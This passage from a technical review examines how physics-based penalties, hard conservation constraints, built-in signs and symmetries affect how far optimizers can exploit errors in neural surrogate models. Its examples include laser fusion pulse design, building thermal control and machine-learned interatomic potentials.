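- The momentum m|v| cannot exceed the total momentum of the exhaust, found by multiplying each portion of ablated mass by its exhaust speed and adding up the results.
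- The kinetic energy ½mv² cannot exceed ½M_lim·w², where w is the speed that a rocket would have reached by expelling the same mass.

The penalty for the mass limit, averaged over the T time steps, is

L_m = (1/T) Σₜ [max(0, m(t) − M_lim(t))]²

The penalty for mass is zero as long as the predicted mass stays below the limit, and grows with the square of any excess. The penalties for momentum and energy have the same form.

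The paper uses inequalities because the limits are approximate. They are derived by assuming steady ablation and estimating the laser's intensity as its power spread over a sphere with the predicted radius. An equality would pull even correct predictions towards these rough estimates, whereas a one-sided penalty doesn't affect predictions below the limits.

With this tolerance, a surrogate could satisfy all three limits and still overrate a pulse. A predicted radius that is too large raises the estimated ablation, which loosens the momentum limit. Also, none of the limits caps the fuel's density or temperature, although the optimizer's reward is the peak product of density, radius and temperature, minus a penalty for excess laser energy.

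The paper compares four kinds of network, each trained with and without the penalty. It tests them on measured pulses, which resemble the training data, and on out-of-distribution pulses made by adding noise to measured ones. The table shows the average error in the position and height of the predicted fusion peak, first without the penalty and then with it.

| Network | Position, in distribution | Position, out of distribution | Height, out of distribution |
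|---|---|---|---|
| Plain feedforward | 2.32 → 2.63 | 10.53 → 9.09 | 0.386 → 0.273 |
| Residual feedforward | 7.92 → 7.43 | 32.13 → 25.80 | 1.131 → 1.118 |
| Convolutional | 2.28 → 4.61 | 9.13 → 9.43 | 0.482 → 0.431 |
| Transformer | 2.19 → 2.45 | 8.02 → 6.30 | 0.310 → 0.252 |

For the transformer, the network chosen for the optimization, the penalty cut the out-of-distribution position error by about a fifth, from 8.02 to 6.30, but raised the in-distribution error from 2.19 to 2.45. The paper describes the out-of-distribution improvement as consistent across architectures, but the convolutional network's position error got slightly worse out of distribution, and its in-distribution error doubled. The height error probably matters more to an optimizer looking for a high peak, and the penalty reduced it out of distribution for all four networks.

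The loss of in-distribution accuracy is a little surprising. If the simulated trajectories always respected the limits, a perfect prediction would incur no penalty. Either some trajectories exceed the approximate limits, or the extra terms made training harder.

### Searching with a frozen surrogate

The authors trained a reinforcement-learning policy to search for pulses that scored well on the transformer surrogate. A separate network converted each proposed pulse into a realistic waveform, so the search could not reach arbitrary pulses. The surrogate stayed frozen in one version, while in another the authors regularly simulated some of the policy's current pulses and retrained the surrogate on the results.

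They then verified the final designs in a two-dimensional simulation, although the surrogate was trained only on one-dimensional ones. The yields are relative to an existing baseline pulse.

| Search method | Verified yield |
|---|---|
| Baseline pulse | 100% |
| Genetic algorithm | 121.9% |
| Policy, frozen surrogate | 126.3% |
| Bayesian optimization | 173.5% |
| Policy, frozen surrogate with extra data | 174.8% |
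| Policy, refreshed surrogate | 246.9% |

The surrogate with extra data was given as many additional simulations as the refreshed one, but its pulses were drawn from the original distribution. The difference between 174.8% and 246.9% therefore suggests that simulating the optimizer's own designs helped more than simulating other pulses. The paper gives one value per method and no spread between runs, so smaller differences, such as the one between Bayesian optimization and the surrogate with extra data, are little evidence that one method is better.

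The frozen surrogate's error grew during the search and eventually spiked, while the refreshed surrogate's error stayed bounded. The frozen surrogate's design still beat the baseline, with more than twice its temperature but only about half its areal density (density times radius), which also matters for fusion.

The frozen surrogate was almost certainly trained with the physics penalty. The paper applies the penalty during initial training and uses the penalized transformer as its default, though it does not repeat this where it describes the frozen version. The penalty was evidently too weak to keep the surrogate accurate on the optimizer's pulses. The study did not compare optimization with and without the penalty, so it is unknown whether the penalty slowed the growth of the error. The gain from 126.3% to 246.9% came from new simulations, so it is not evidence that the penalty helped.

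### A penalty on the design instead of the surrogate

In *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion*, Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues (2026) applied a penalty when training a pulse generator. The generator receives a desired fusion outcome and the properties of a fuel pellet, and produces a laser pulse. Its loss has three terms, which reward similarity to known pulses, reward agreement between the requested outcome and a surrogate's prediction, and penalize pulses that use more laser energy than a reference pulse. The surrogate is an ordinary feedforward network trained on simulations, with no physics penalty.

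The authors acknowledge that the generator may exploit the surrogate's errors, and they expect the similarity term and the energy penalty to filter out implausible pulses. However, the surrogate can still overrate a pulse within the energy budget, so the energy penalty blocks only exploitation that relies on exceeding that budget.

Without the energy penalty, average excess energy doubled from 1.59% to 3.21% for a diffusion model, which generates a pulse by gradually removing noise. It rose from 0.66% to 0.78% for an LSTM and barely changed for a transformer. The error in the fusion outcome increased slightly for all three, for example from 1.93% to 1.99% for the diffusion model. But this error was computed with the surrogate, so a generator that exploited the surrogate would also score well on it. The ablation therefore cannot show whether the penalty reduces exploitation.

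With the penalty in place, the two best generators had similar errors in the full simulator. The diffusion model's error was 2.07%, and the LSTM's was 2.01%, compared with 1.65% on the surrogate, so there was little exploitation on ordinary requests. A likely reason is that the generated pulses stayed close to known ones. Pulses that the diffusion model generated for unfamiliar pellets were on average no farther from the training data than ordinary test pulses. A direct search over 12 parameters of the pulse shape often left the training data and had an outcome error of 10%, though the coarser description of the pulse also contributed to that error.

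In a harder test, the models were asked for 10% more yield than each of 60 pulses that already performed well. Twenty candidates were generated for each pulse, and the one with the highest predicted yield that met the constraints was selected. In the full simulator, the diffusion model's selected pulses improved the yield by 17.74% on average, and 86% of them exceeded the 10% target. The LSTM's improved it by only 2.79% on average. The constraints included a predicted gain of at least 10%, so if every selected pulse met them, the surrogate overestimated the LSTM's gains by at least seven percentage points on average. The LSTM had been trained with the same energy penalty as the diffusion model and had a lower error on ordinary requests.

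Luna Gutierrez and colleagues also tried a physics-informed surrogate, with a penalty for violating energy conservation. Its test error was 2.31%, against 1.40% for the plain network. They argue that the penalty is redundant and biases the fit because the simulated data already conserve energy, and that energy conservation does not apply naturally to summary outcomes such as total yield. This version also used a different activation function, which they say contributed to the higher error, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

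The redundancy argument is convincing for inputs with plenty of data. A penalty can add information where there are no simulations, but the comparison measured error on test data similar to the training data, where that information would be least useful.

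## Signs and conservation laws built into the network

Unlike a penalty, a hard constraint holds even at inputs never checked during training. Balances, which require certain quantities to add up, are among the simplest laws to enforce this way.

### Two ways to close a balance

Suppose a separator splits a feed of 10 kg per second into a product stream and a waste stream. Mass is conserved, so the two flows must add up to 10. At one setting, the true flows are 4 for the product and 6 for the waste, but a plain network predicts 7 and 5, which total 2 kg per second more than the feed.

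One remedy is to have the network predict only one flow and then calculate the other by subtraction. *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2019) does this for any number of linear balances. With p outputs and n balances, the network predicts p − n outputs, and fixed final layers calculate the remaining n.

Projection keeps both predictions but moves them by the smallest distance that closes the balance. Chen, Constante Flores and Li (2024), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Linear Equality Constraints*, write the balances as Ax + By = b, where x are the inputs and y the outputs. If the network predicts ŷ, the corrected prediction is

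ỹ = ŷ − Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹(Ax + Bŷ − b)

The last bracket is the error in the balance. For the separator, A = −1, B = (1 1) and b = 0, so BBᵀ = 2 and the formula subtracts half of the surplus from each flow.

| Prediction | Product | Waste | Total | Product overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 7 | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| Waste computed by subtraction | 7 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Product computed by subtraction | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
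| Projection | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| True flows | 4 | 6 | 10 | – |

If the true flows satisfy the balance, projection never increases the sum of the squared errors. Here the sum falls from 10 to 8. The error in a single output can still grow, as the waste error does here, from 1 to 2. Subtraction can increase the sum, and its result depends on which flow the engineer chooses to compute that way.

Both methods need linear balances, but the flow of one substance in a mixture is the product of two variables, total flow and concentration. Mohammadi, Budman and Pulsipher (2026), in *PL-KKT-hPINN*, divide the input range into regions and project onto a linear approximation in each, so the balance closes only approximately. Iftakher, Golder and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints*, solve for the nearest point that satisfies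 the nonlinear equations, which closes the balance to machine precision.

### A balance can close while every term is wrong

Suppose at another setting the network predicts 9 and 1, and the true flows are again 4 and 6. The prediction already adds up to 10, so projection doesn't change it, even though it overestimates the product by 5. An optimizer maximizing product would choose this setting over the first.

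If e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the two flows, a closed balance means that

(e₁ + e₂)² = e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂ = 0

With errors of 5 and −5, this is 25 + 25 − 50 = 0, so the individual errors can be any size if they cancel. Beucler and colleagues derive the general version of this equation and note that it can't be used to predict in advance how accurate a constrained network will be.

A balance limits optimism more effectively when combined with an inequality. With a feed of 10, conservation of mass alone would allow a product flow of 15 and a waste flow of −5. If neither flow can be negative, the product cannot exceed the feed, so the exploitation gap is at most 6 where the true product flow is 4. The method of Iftakher and colleagues handles both kinds of constraint.

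Beucler and colleagues tested their method on a climate model. Their network predicts how clouds and convection redistribute heat and water in a column of air. It has more than 200 outputs, which must satisfy four balances (energy, water and two kinds of radiation), and was trained on 42 million samples. The network satisfied the balances almost perfectly, and its average squared error was within 3% of the best unconstrained network's. The outputs computed by subtraction had larger errors, and when the researchers used subtraction for the output at a different altitude, the extra error moved there. Giving these outputs more weight in the training loss removed the extra error.

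Conservation laws alone are not enough when an optimizer leaves the training data. Beucler and colleagues warn that obeying these laws does not guarantee good predictions far outside the training set, and give the tropics of a warmer climate as an example.

Chen and colleagues used simulated chemical processes to compare projection against a penalty. The table shows the average test error for two of the processes, in thousandths of each variable's largest value.

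| Network | Chemical plant | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.04 | 4.29 |
| Plain, projected after training | 1.02 | 4.28 |
| Penalty for violating the balance | 4.20 | 15.55 |
| Projection during training | 0.77 | 3.50 |

The gain came from training the network with the projection in place, and it extended to outputs that don't appear in any balance equation. Applying the projection only after training hardly helped. The penalty did badly partly because its weight has to be tuned by trial and error, so a better-tuned penalty might have narrowed the gap. The tests used new samples from the same simulators and no optimizer.

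Chen and colleagues give another reason for exact balances when engineers model a plant as a chain of surrogates, one per unit. A small surplus of mass in one unit passes to the next and can grow along the chain. An optimizer could then favour designs that gain mass at every step, though Chen and colleagues did not look for this effect.

### Effects with a known sign

Sometimes the known law gives only the direction of an effect. Heating a room makes it warmer, but how much warmer depends on the building. One way to build this direction into a network is to allow only positive weights on every path from the input to the output, and only increasing activation functions. The slope of the output with respect to that input cannot then be negative, because it is a sum over the paths of products of weights and activation slopes, none of which is negative.

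Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021), in *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, use a simpler construction. They split the temperature T of a room into two parts, D and E, and update both every 15 minutes:

T = D + E

D(k+1) = D(k) + f(D(k), x(k))

E(k+1) = E(k) + a·u(k) − b·(T(k) − T_out(k)) − c·(T(k) − T_next(k))

Here u is the heating power, T_out the outdoor temperature and T_next the temperature of the adjoining room. The function f is a neural network whose only inputs are D and x, which contains the solar radiation, time and date. Gradient descent fits f together with the coefficients a, b and c. Cooling counts as negative power and has its own coefficient.

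Applying the equations repeatedly shows that one unit of heating raises the temperature j steps later by

a·(1 − b − c)^(j−1)

This is positive at every later step if a, b and c are positive and b + c is less than 1. The proof works because the heating power and the outside temperatures are not inputs to f, so the network cannot cancel their effect. The same argument shows that warmer weather or a warmer adjoining room always raises the prediction. The argument does not cover sunshine, which enters the model only through f.

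Gradient descent started from values of a, b and c based on rules of thumb, such as that full heating warms the room by 1 °C in two hours. These rules give a = 0.125 and b = c = 0.0025. With those values, 15 minutes of full heating raises the predicted temperature by 0.125 °C, and about 0.08 °C of that remains a day later.

### Temperatures in a Swiss apartment

The data come from about three years of measurements in an apartment in Dübendorf, Switzerland, which has two bedrooms with a living room between them. The first study modelled one bedroom and predicted its temperature three days ahead. After 72 hours, the average error was 0.88 °C, compared with 1.48 °C for a simple physical model that treats the walls as resistances to heat flow and the room as a store of heat. In the first hour, the physical model was more accurate, with an error of 0.19 °C against 0.31 °C.

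An LSTM without the built-in physics fitted the training data much better, with an average loss of 0.76 against 1.91 in scaled units. On the validation data it did worse, at 2.17 against 1.78. It also predicted higher temperatures with cooling on than with heating on.

*Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to all three rooms and compares it with more alternatives on over 750 three-day sequences.

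| Model | Average error | Sign of heating guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear physical model | 1.79 °C | Yes |
| Linear model plus an unrestricted network | 1.79 °C | No |
| Linear model plus a network without access to heating | 1.50 °C | Yes |
| LSTM | 1.27 °C | No |
| LSTM with a penalty for wrong signs | 1.37 °C | No |
| Physically consistent networks (three versions) | 1.17 to 1.25 °C | Yes |

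The built-in signs did not reduce accuracy here. They may have improved it slightly, but the weakest of the three versions beat the LSTM by only a small margin, given that results varied by 0.01 to 0.04 °C between training runs. The validation data were also used to select the networks' weights, so the errors reported for all the neural networks are probably a little too low.

The models differed far more in their response to heating. Di Natale and colleagues switched off the power in two rooms and either heated the third, cooled it or left it alone. The physically consistent network predicted that the heated room would become warmer and that the warmth would spread to its neighbours. The LSTM, with or without the penalty, predicted almost the same temperatures in all three cases, and sometimes predicted lower temperatures with heating than with cooling.

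The researchers suspect that the recordings explain this. The apartment has large east-facing windows, so the sun strongly affects its temperature. Every controller used during the recordings was meant to keep the rooms comfortable, so they all reacted to the weather in much the same way. A network could therefore predict the temperature from the weather and the time without using the heating input, because the prediction would already include the controllers' usual reaction.

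The penalty should have prevented this, and its weight was high. But it applied only where heating lowered the predicted temperature, so the network could avoid it by ignoring the heating. This fits the measured slopes, which were closer to zero with the penalty but negative just as often.

A correct sign did not ensure a correct size either. The linear model has a positive heating coefficient by construction, but it also showed no significant effect of heating. The physically consistent networks did predict a clear effect, but its size may come largely from the rules of thumb used to set the starting values. In the first study, the coefficients moved only slowly from their starting values, and unrealistic ones could make the model much worse. If the size does come from the rules of thumb, the engineers' estimate supplied information that was missing from the recordings and unavailable to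 the LSTM. Nobody measured how the rooms would have responded to the altered heating plans, so the tests confirm the direction of the effect but not its size.

### What a controller would do with these models

An energy-saving controller often uses model predictive control. It compares many heating plans in the model, picks the one that uses the least energy while keeping the predicted temperature comfortable, carries out its first step, and repeats the process with a new measurement. The model is the surrogate and the heating plan is the design.

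Neither study ran a controller on its models, so this example is an inference. In the recordings, rooms that were at 21 °C on a winter afternoon stayed near that temperature because the heating was on. A model that ignores heating would therefore predict about 21 °C for every heating plan. A controller using that model would choose the cheapest plan, which is to switch the heating off, and the room would get cold.

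New measurements might not correct the mistake. In the recordings, a room that had cooled to 18 °C usually warmed up again because the controller in use at the time heated it. The model could predict the same recovery without heating, and a controller relying on that prediction would keep the heating off. If the model has the wrong sign, the controller could even cool a room that is already too cold, provided its objective gives the comfort limit more weight than the energy bill.

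A built-in sign rules out that last plan, and a reasonable heating coefficient rules out the others. If the coefficient is positive but far too small, a controller with a strict comfort limit would heat more than necessary, while one that weighs comfort against cost might heat too little because the predicted gain in comfort would not justify the cost. Frequent measurements would limit the damage from moderate errors.

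Bünning, Huber and colleagues (2021) compared models for predictive control of a residential building in *Physics-informed linear regression is competitive with two Machine Learning methods*. "Competitive" is a much weaker result than the apartment study would suggest. A model that ignored heating would have been easy to beat, so the two machine-learning methods presumably did not ignore it. Whether a black-box model fails under control probably depends on how much the heating in its training data varied independently of the weather.

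### Dynamics from a learned energy function

Some laws restrict how outputs change from place to place or over time. To build in such a law, modelers usually have the network learn one function and calculate the outputs as its derivatives. For a two-dimensional flow of an incompressible fluid, a network can predict a function ψ(x, y) that gives the velocities u = ∂ψ/∂y and v = −∂ψ/∂x. Then ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y is zero for any ψ, so the predicted flow conserves mass everywhere. *Linearly Constrained Neural Networks* (2020) generalizes this construction to other linear constraints and reports better performance than with a penalty.

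Hamiltonian neural networks apply the same idea to motion. The network learns an energy function H of the position q and the momentum p, and the motion follows from

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

By the chain rule, H changes at the rate (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q), which is zero. The model therefore conserves H exactly, even with random weights. (Models of atoms often derive forces from a learned energy in a similar way.)

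The model conserves the learned H, which may differ from the true energy. For a mass on a spring, the stored energy is ½kq², where k is the stiffness. With 8 units of energy and k = 4, the mass swings out to q = 2. A network that has learned k = 1 conserves its learned energy perfectly but predicts that the mass swings out to q = 4. An optimizer could not exploit this model by creating energy from nothing, but it could plan for the mass to swing farther than the real spring allows with that energy.

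Friction gradually brings a real mass on a spring to rest, but a Hamiltonian network without extra terms predicts that the energy never declines. *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2022) therefore examines which of the built-in properties produces the good predictions. The candidates include energy conservation and the symplectic property, which means that a group of nearby starting states keeps the same total area in the plane of position and momentum as it moves.

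A third is second-order structure. The rate of change of position is by definition the velocity, so the network has to learn only the acceleration. The paper takes this property from the Hamiltonian framework and adds it to neural ODEs, networks that learn rates of change with no built-in mechanics. Their performance improved, and the method also applies to systems that violate the Hamiltonian assumptions.

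Second-order structure constrains the network much less than energy conservation does, but it holds with or without friction. For the spring, the network can learn an acceleration of −(k/m)q without friction or −(k/m)q − (r/m)v with it, where m is the mass, v the velocity and r the strength of the friction. A network built to conserve energy could not learn the second formula, whatever data it was trained on.

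## Symmetry and energy conservation in models of atoms

An isolated group of atoms keeps its total energy constant, unlike a machine that loses mechanical energy to friction. A model of atoms can therefore conserve energy by construction without contradicting the data. Atoms also obey exact symmetries, which modellers can build in as hard constraints.

### Invariance and equivariance

Rotating a water molecule changes the coordinates of its three atoms but not its energy. The energy is invariant, meaning that the rotation leaves it unchanged. The forces on the atoms are equivariant, meaning that they turn with the molecule. For a rotation g, a molecule x, its energy V and its forces f,

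V(gx) = V(x) and f(gx) = g f(x)

The energy also stays the same when the molecule moves elsewhere, when its mirror image replaces it, or when two atoms of the same element swap places. A model that computes the energy only from the distances between atoms and treats all atoms of an element alike has all these symmetries.

A network that takes raw coordinates as input may predict a different energy for each orientation of the same molecule, and an optimizer would pick the orientation with the most favorable error. This is the selection effect that Smith and Winkler described. In an invariant model, every orientation has the same error, so choosing among them causes no disappointment.

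Symmetry does not help with designs that are not equivalent to any in the training data. If all the training examples have bond angles near 105°, no rotation or swap turns one of them into a molecule with an angle of 60°, so the prediction for that molecule is an ordinary extrapolation.

### How a symmetric model can have false minima

An interatomic potential gives the energy of a group of atoms as a function of their positions. The reference energies usually come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of atoms. A machine-learned potential is a surrogate for DFT.

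To predict which crystal a substance forms, researchers look for the arrangement of atoms with the lowest energy. A random structure search places atoms at random in a repeating cell, moves them along the predicted forces until they reach a local minimum (relaxation), and repeats this many times. Because the search minimizes energy, an arrangement looks better than it is when the model predicts too low an energy for it. A false minimum is an arrangement that is stable in the model but not in reality.

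In an invented example, a model gives two atoms the potential V = −2 + 0.5r, where r is their distance in ångströms (tenths of a nanometre) and V is in electronvolts. It exactly fits two training energies, −1 at r = 2 and −0.5 at r = 3. It has every symmetry listed above because it depends only on the distance. But its lowest value is at r = 0, where both atoms are in the same place and real atoms would repel each other very strongly.

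Real potentials can fail in the same way. *Nutmeg and SPICE* (2024) explains that overlapping atoms never occur in the training data because their energy is so high, which means a model cannot learn that it is high. In *Global structure searches under varying temperatures and pressures* (2025), a study of silicon, relaxations that started with atoms too close together often failed or ended in anomalous structures with strongly negative energies. The researchers had to discard such starting points.

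A potential for lead had holes of this kind at distances of 1.3 to 1.7 Å. *Benchmarking empirical and machine-learned interatomic potentials using phase diagram predictions for Lead* (2026) reports that many relaxed structures contained a few atoms that close together. These were only local minima and never appeared in statistical sampling of the potential, so the holes must be tiny and irrelevant to lead's average behaviour. The minimizer still reached them, though a different minimizer did so less often.

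### Searches that retrain the potential

Researchers recognized early that a fixed potential would mislead a search. In *Data-driven learning of total and local energies in elemental boron* (2017), Deringer, Pickard and Csányi fitted a potential to the DFT energies of 1,500 random structures. In each of four rounds, they then ran random structure searches on the potential, computed DFT energies for structures from early and late in the relaxations, and refitted the potential. The final data came from 8,388 DFT calculations, including 3,000 on the end points of these searches.

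In the early rounds, the usual settings did not produce a stable potential, so the researchers had to make it smoother, which made it respond less to small shifts in the atoms' positions. They returned to the sharper setting for the final fit, which reproduced the energies more accurately. The method found the known ground state of a 12-atom cell, but this was not a blind test, because early versions could find that structure only if the training data already contained distorted copies of it.

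Podryabinkin, Tikhonov and colleagues (2018), in *Accelerating crystal structure prediction by machine-learning interatomic potentials with active learning*, automated the choice of which structures to compute. Their potential is linear in its parameters, so each prediction is a weighted sum of the training energies. The same is true of the two-atom example:

- At r = 2.5, the prediction is 0.5·V(2) + 0.5·V(3).
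- At r = 0, it is 3·V(2) − 2·V(3).

The extrapolation grade is the size of the largest weight, here 0.5 and 3. When the grade exceeds a threshold above 1, the method runs DFT on that structure and refits the model before continuing the relaxation. Podryabinkin and colleagues built all the physical symmetries into their model and still warn that extrapolation can produce unphysically low energies.

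For carbon, the method evaluated more than 19,000 structures with about 1,300 DFT calculations, and it found graphite, diamond and lonsdaleite. For boron, it evaluated over 400 million structures with about 5,000 DFT calculations. The researchers also used DFT to relax again every candidate whose energy was within 100 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom of the best candidate's.

This final check catches false minima but cannot recover true minima that the potential lacks. In DFT, boron has four similar structures with energies within 8 meV per atom of each other. Only two were minima of the learned potential, and the other two relaxed into one of those.

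### Tests of current potentials

*Generalizing Abell-Tersoff bond-order potential with explicit high-order many-body correlations* (2026) compares three learned potentials in random searches with eight atoms, for an element whose most stable form has the diamond structure. Two of them, a Gaussian approximation potential and an atomic cluster expansion, are flexible models with the full set of symmetries. Both assigned some unphysical structures lower energies than diamond. These structures were very sparse for the Gaussian approximation potential, with all atoms more than 3.6 Å apart, and very dense for the atomic cluster expansion.

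The third, which the paper introduces, is a bond-order potential. It calculates the energy as a sum over bonds, with each bond's strength depending on the surrounding atoms. All four independently trained versions ranked diamond lowest in energy. The comparison suggests that a physical form for the energy can prevent false minima that symmetry alone does not, although the developers were testing their own method and covered only one element.

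Universal potentials rely instead on much more training data, which covers most of the periodic table, so users don't have to fit a potential for each substance. *Benchmarking Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials on Elemental Systems* (2025) tested such potentials in searches on pure elements. Marcial, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) extended this to compounds in *Performance of universal machine learning potentials in global optimization*. They ran evolutionary searches, which also combine and mutate good structures, with twelve potentials and checked the best candidates with DFT. Each run relaxed about 10,000 structures.

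Nearly all the potentials found most of the true ground states. The main exception was M3GNet, the oldest, which preferred a wrong structure for 10 of the 11 compounds in the main comparison. Silver perchlorate (AgClO₄) was the exception among the compounds, because all twelve potentials preferred false structures containing oxygen molecules. Eleven of them put the energy of the best false structure 157 to 221 meV per atom below that of the real crystal, and the twelfth put it about 10,000 meV per atom below. The real crystal is more stable, so each potential misjudged the energy difference by at least that much. Marcial and colleagues think that oxygen molecules were too rare in the training data and expect retraining to fix the problem.

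Rotational invariance does not explain which models did well. Unlike M3GNet, PET-MAD is not rotationally invariant by construction, and it had about half as many training structures, yet it ranked a wrong structure above the correct one for only two of the 11 compounds. Built-in invariance was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for good results, although the models also differ in size and in the variety of their data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of symmetry.

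The searches also exposed a weakness in DFT itself, which is that its versions can disagree about which structure is more stable. For the compound Na₂CN₂, the searches found a structure with an energy 1.9 meV per atom below that of the known crystal in the version used for verification, but 16 to 56 meV per atom above it in all the other versions the team tried. The surrogate's prediction passed verification but was probably wrong. For MgB₃C₃, the new structure had a lower energy than those proposed before in every version of DFT.

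### Adding a known repulsion

Physicists know how atoms repel each other at very short distances, so a model need not learn it. The most common formula is the Ziegler–Biersack–Littmark (ZBL) potential:

E(r) = ψ(r) · (Z₁Z₂e² / 4πε₀r) · φ(r/a)

The middle factor is the electrical repulsion between two nuclei with Z₁ and Z₂ protons. The function φ reduces this repulsion to account for the electrons around the nuclei, over a length a that depends on Z₁ and Z₂. The formula does not describe chemical bonds, so the factor ψ smoothly reduces it to zero before the distance between the atoms grows to a normal bond length.

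In *Nine-element machine-learned interatomic potentials for multiphase refractory alloys* (2026), the learned part is fitted to the DFT energy minus this repulsion. Both of the paper's potentials stay smooth and well-behaved as the distance between two atoms approaches zero. In *Bayesian optimization of atomic structures with prior probabilities from universal interatomic potentials* (2024), the search uses a Gaussian process with a similar repulsion in its prior. A Gaussian process returns to its prior far from its data, so this one predicts a high energy for overlapping atoms instead of an average energy.

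*Improving robustness and training efficiency of machine-learned potentials* (2025) reports tests with and without the ZBL repulsion term on LLZO, a ceramic that conducts lithium. A small training set was enough when the term was included, but without it, simulations with rapid heating became unstable and produced many unphysical structures. The simulations followed atoms as they moved, so they show only that the repulsion keeps heated atoms out of regions where the model wrongly predicts low energy. A minimizer searches for such regions more systematically, so it would be a harder test.

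In the two-atom example, a repulsion that acts below 1.5 Å removes the minimum at r = 0. The search then settles near 1.5 Å, where the straight line still predicts −1.25, lower than any training energy. The repulsion doesn't act between 1.5 Å and the nearest data at 2 Å, so the potential still extrapolates there.

The same limit applies to the false minima described above. *ILMlip* (2026), a family of universal potentials, switches the repulsion off beyond 0.65 times the sum of the two atoms' covalent radii. For lead, this cutoff is about 1.9 Å, so the repulsion would act on the holes at 1.3 to 1.7 Å. For oxygen, the cutoff is about 0.86 Å, shorter than the 1.21 Å between the atoms in an oxygen molecule, so the repulsion would not affect the false structures of silver perchlorate. It could not affect the very sparse structures either.

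### Forces that do not come from an energy

Most potentials predict an energy and calculate the forces as its negative gradient. The forces are then conservative, meaning that they do no net work on atoms that return to their starting positions. Some newer models predict the forces directly, because calculating a gradient takes time. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, estimate that direct prediction typically makes a model two to three times faster to run and about three times faster to train. In their own test on 192 atoms, one step took 8.6 milliseconds with direct forces and 19.4 with conservative ones.

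A model that predicts forces directly can leave an optimizer with no energy to minimize. For example, an atom might sit in a ring-shaped valley with a radius of 1 Å, where the true force along the valley floor is zero. If the model predicts a force of 0.01 electronvolts per ångström that always points clockwise, an optimizer following it would circle forever, apparently going downhill by 0.06 electronvolts per lap. No energy function has such a gradient, because the energy after a full lap must equal the energy at the start. A model that learns an energy has a lowest point in the valley, though it may be in the wrong place.

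Bigi and colleagues relaxed displaced molecules and samples of liquid water with several models. The table shows how often the forces fell below a strict limit within 1,000 steps.

| Model | Forces | Water molecule | Liquid water | Small organic molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | From energy | 94% | 83% | 94% |
| SevenNet | From energy | 81% | 88% | 92% |
| ORB | Direct | 69% | 9% | 1% |
| PET | From energy | 83% | 58% | – |
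| PET | Direct | 75% | 52% | – |
| SOAP-BPNN | From energy | 91% | 59% | – |
| SOAP-BPNN | Direct | 79% | 0% | – |

ORB was more accurate than MACE and SevenNet on standard benchmarks, so benchmark accuracy did not predict success here. ORB also differs from them in other ways, so the last four rows are the fairer comparison. Predicting forces directly made the accurate PET model 6 to 8 percentage points worse, but made the less accurate SOAP-BPNN useless for liquid water.

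Failing to converge differs from exploitation because the user can see that a relaxation has not finished, but it still adds computation to a search. In the tests by Marcial and colleagues, EquiformerV2, the only model with purely direct forces, had the second-lowest error in ranking structures. Yet its shortlists contained an average of 13 near-copies of the true ground state, compared with 1.0 to 1.4 for the other models, and each copy needed its own DFT calculation. EquiformerV2 also has small jumps in its predicted energies, so the direct forces may not be the only cause.

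Errors in energy conservation also accumulate over time. In simulations of water that should have kept the total energy constant, direct PET forces heated the water by about 7 trillion degrees per second. At that rate, water starting at room temperature would reach about 1,000 kelvin in a tenth of a nanosecond. ORB heated it ten times faster. Yet the PET forces were nearly conservative, scoring 0.004 on a scale from 0 (fully conservative) to 1.

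A thermostat, which adjusts the atoms' speeds during a simulation, can hide the problem. With one type of thermostat, the average temperature in ORB's simulation was within about 1 degree of the target, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms were 70 degrees too cold.

Bigi and colleagues recommend combining direct and conservative forces. A model that predicts both can use direct forces at most steps and correct them with conservative forces at every eighth step. Simulations run this way matched fully conservative ones almost exactly and were only about 20% slower than those using direct forces alone. They also expect direct forces to become less harmful as models grow more accurate, because the forces in the training data are conservative.

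### When the symmetry is wrong

A molecule and its mirror image have the same energy in isolation, but two mirror-image drugs can bind very differently to the same protein. Reflecting the drug and the protein together would leave the binding unchanged. A model whose predictions stay the same when the drug alone is reflected applies the symmetry to only part of the system.

Suppose that two mirror-image designs have true values of 1.0 and 0.6 and occur equally often in the data. An invariant model has to predict the same value for both. Predicting the mean, 0.8, minimizes the mean squared error, which is then 0.2² = 0.04. The optimizer cannot use this prediction to choose between the designs. If it picks at random, the exploitation gap averages zero, because the result is 0.2 better than predicted as often as it is 0.2 worse. The average regret, however, is 0.2.

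Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, prove the general version. A design and all its transformed copies form an orbit, written Gx. An invariant model h predicts a single value per orbit, so its error cannot be smaller than the variance of the true function f within the orbit. Averaging over all orbits gives

E[(h − f)²] ≥ ∫_F p(Gx) · Var_Gx(f) dx

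Here F contains one representative of each orbit, and p(Gx) is the probability that a data point falls in the orbit of x. If a quarter of the data comes from pairs like the one above and the symmetry is correct for the rest, the bound is 0.01. Wang and colleagues also derive a version for equivariant models.

The bound concerns only the average error on the data. Suppose 90% of the data for the pair comes from the design worth 1.0. The best single prediction is then 0.96, and the mean squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.014. But an optimizer that picks the other design gets 0.6 instead of the predicted 0.96, so the exploitation gap grows from 0.2 to 0.36.

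Wang and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated robot with two tasks. Mirroring the scene also mirrored the correct action when the robot stacked blocks, but not when it sorted objects by pushing red ones left and yellow ones right. The success rate of a network with built-in mirror symmetry closely followed its theoretical limit, which falls from 100% with stacking alone to 50% with sorting alone. An ordinary network did about equally well on any mix of the two tasks.

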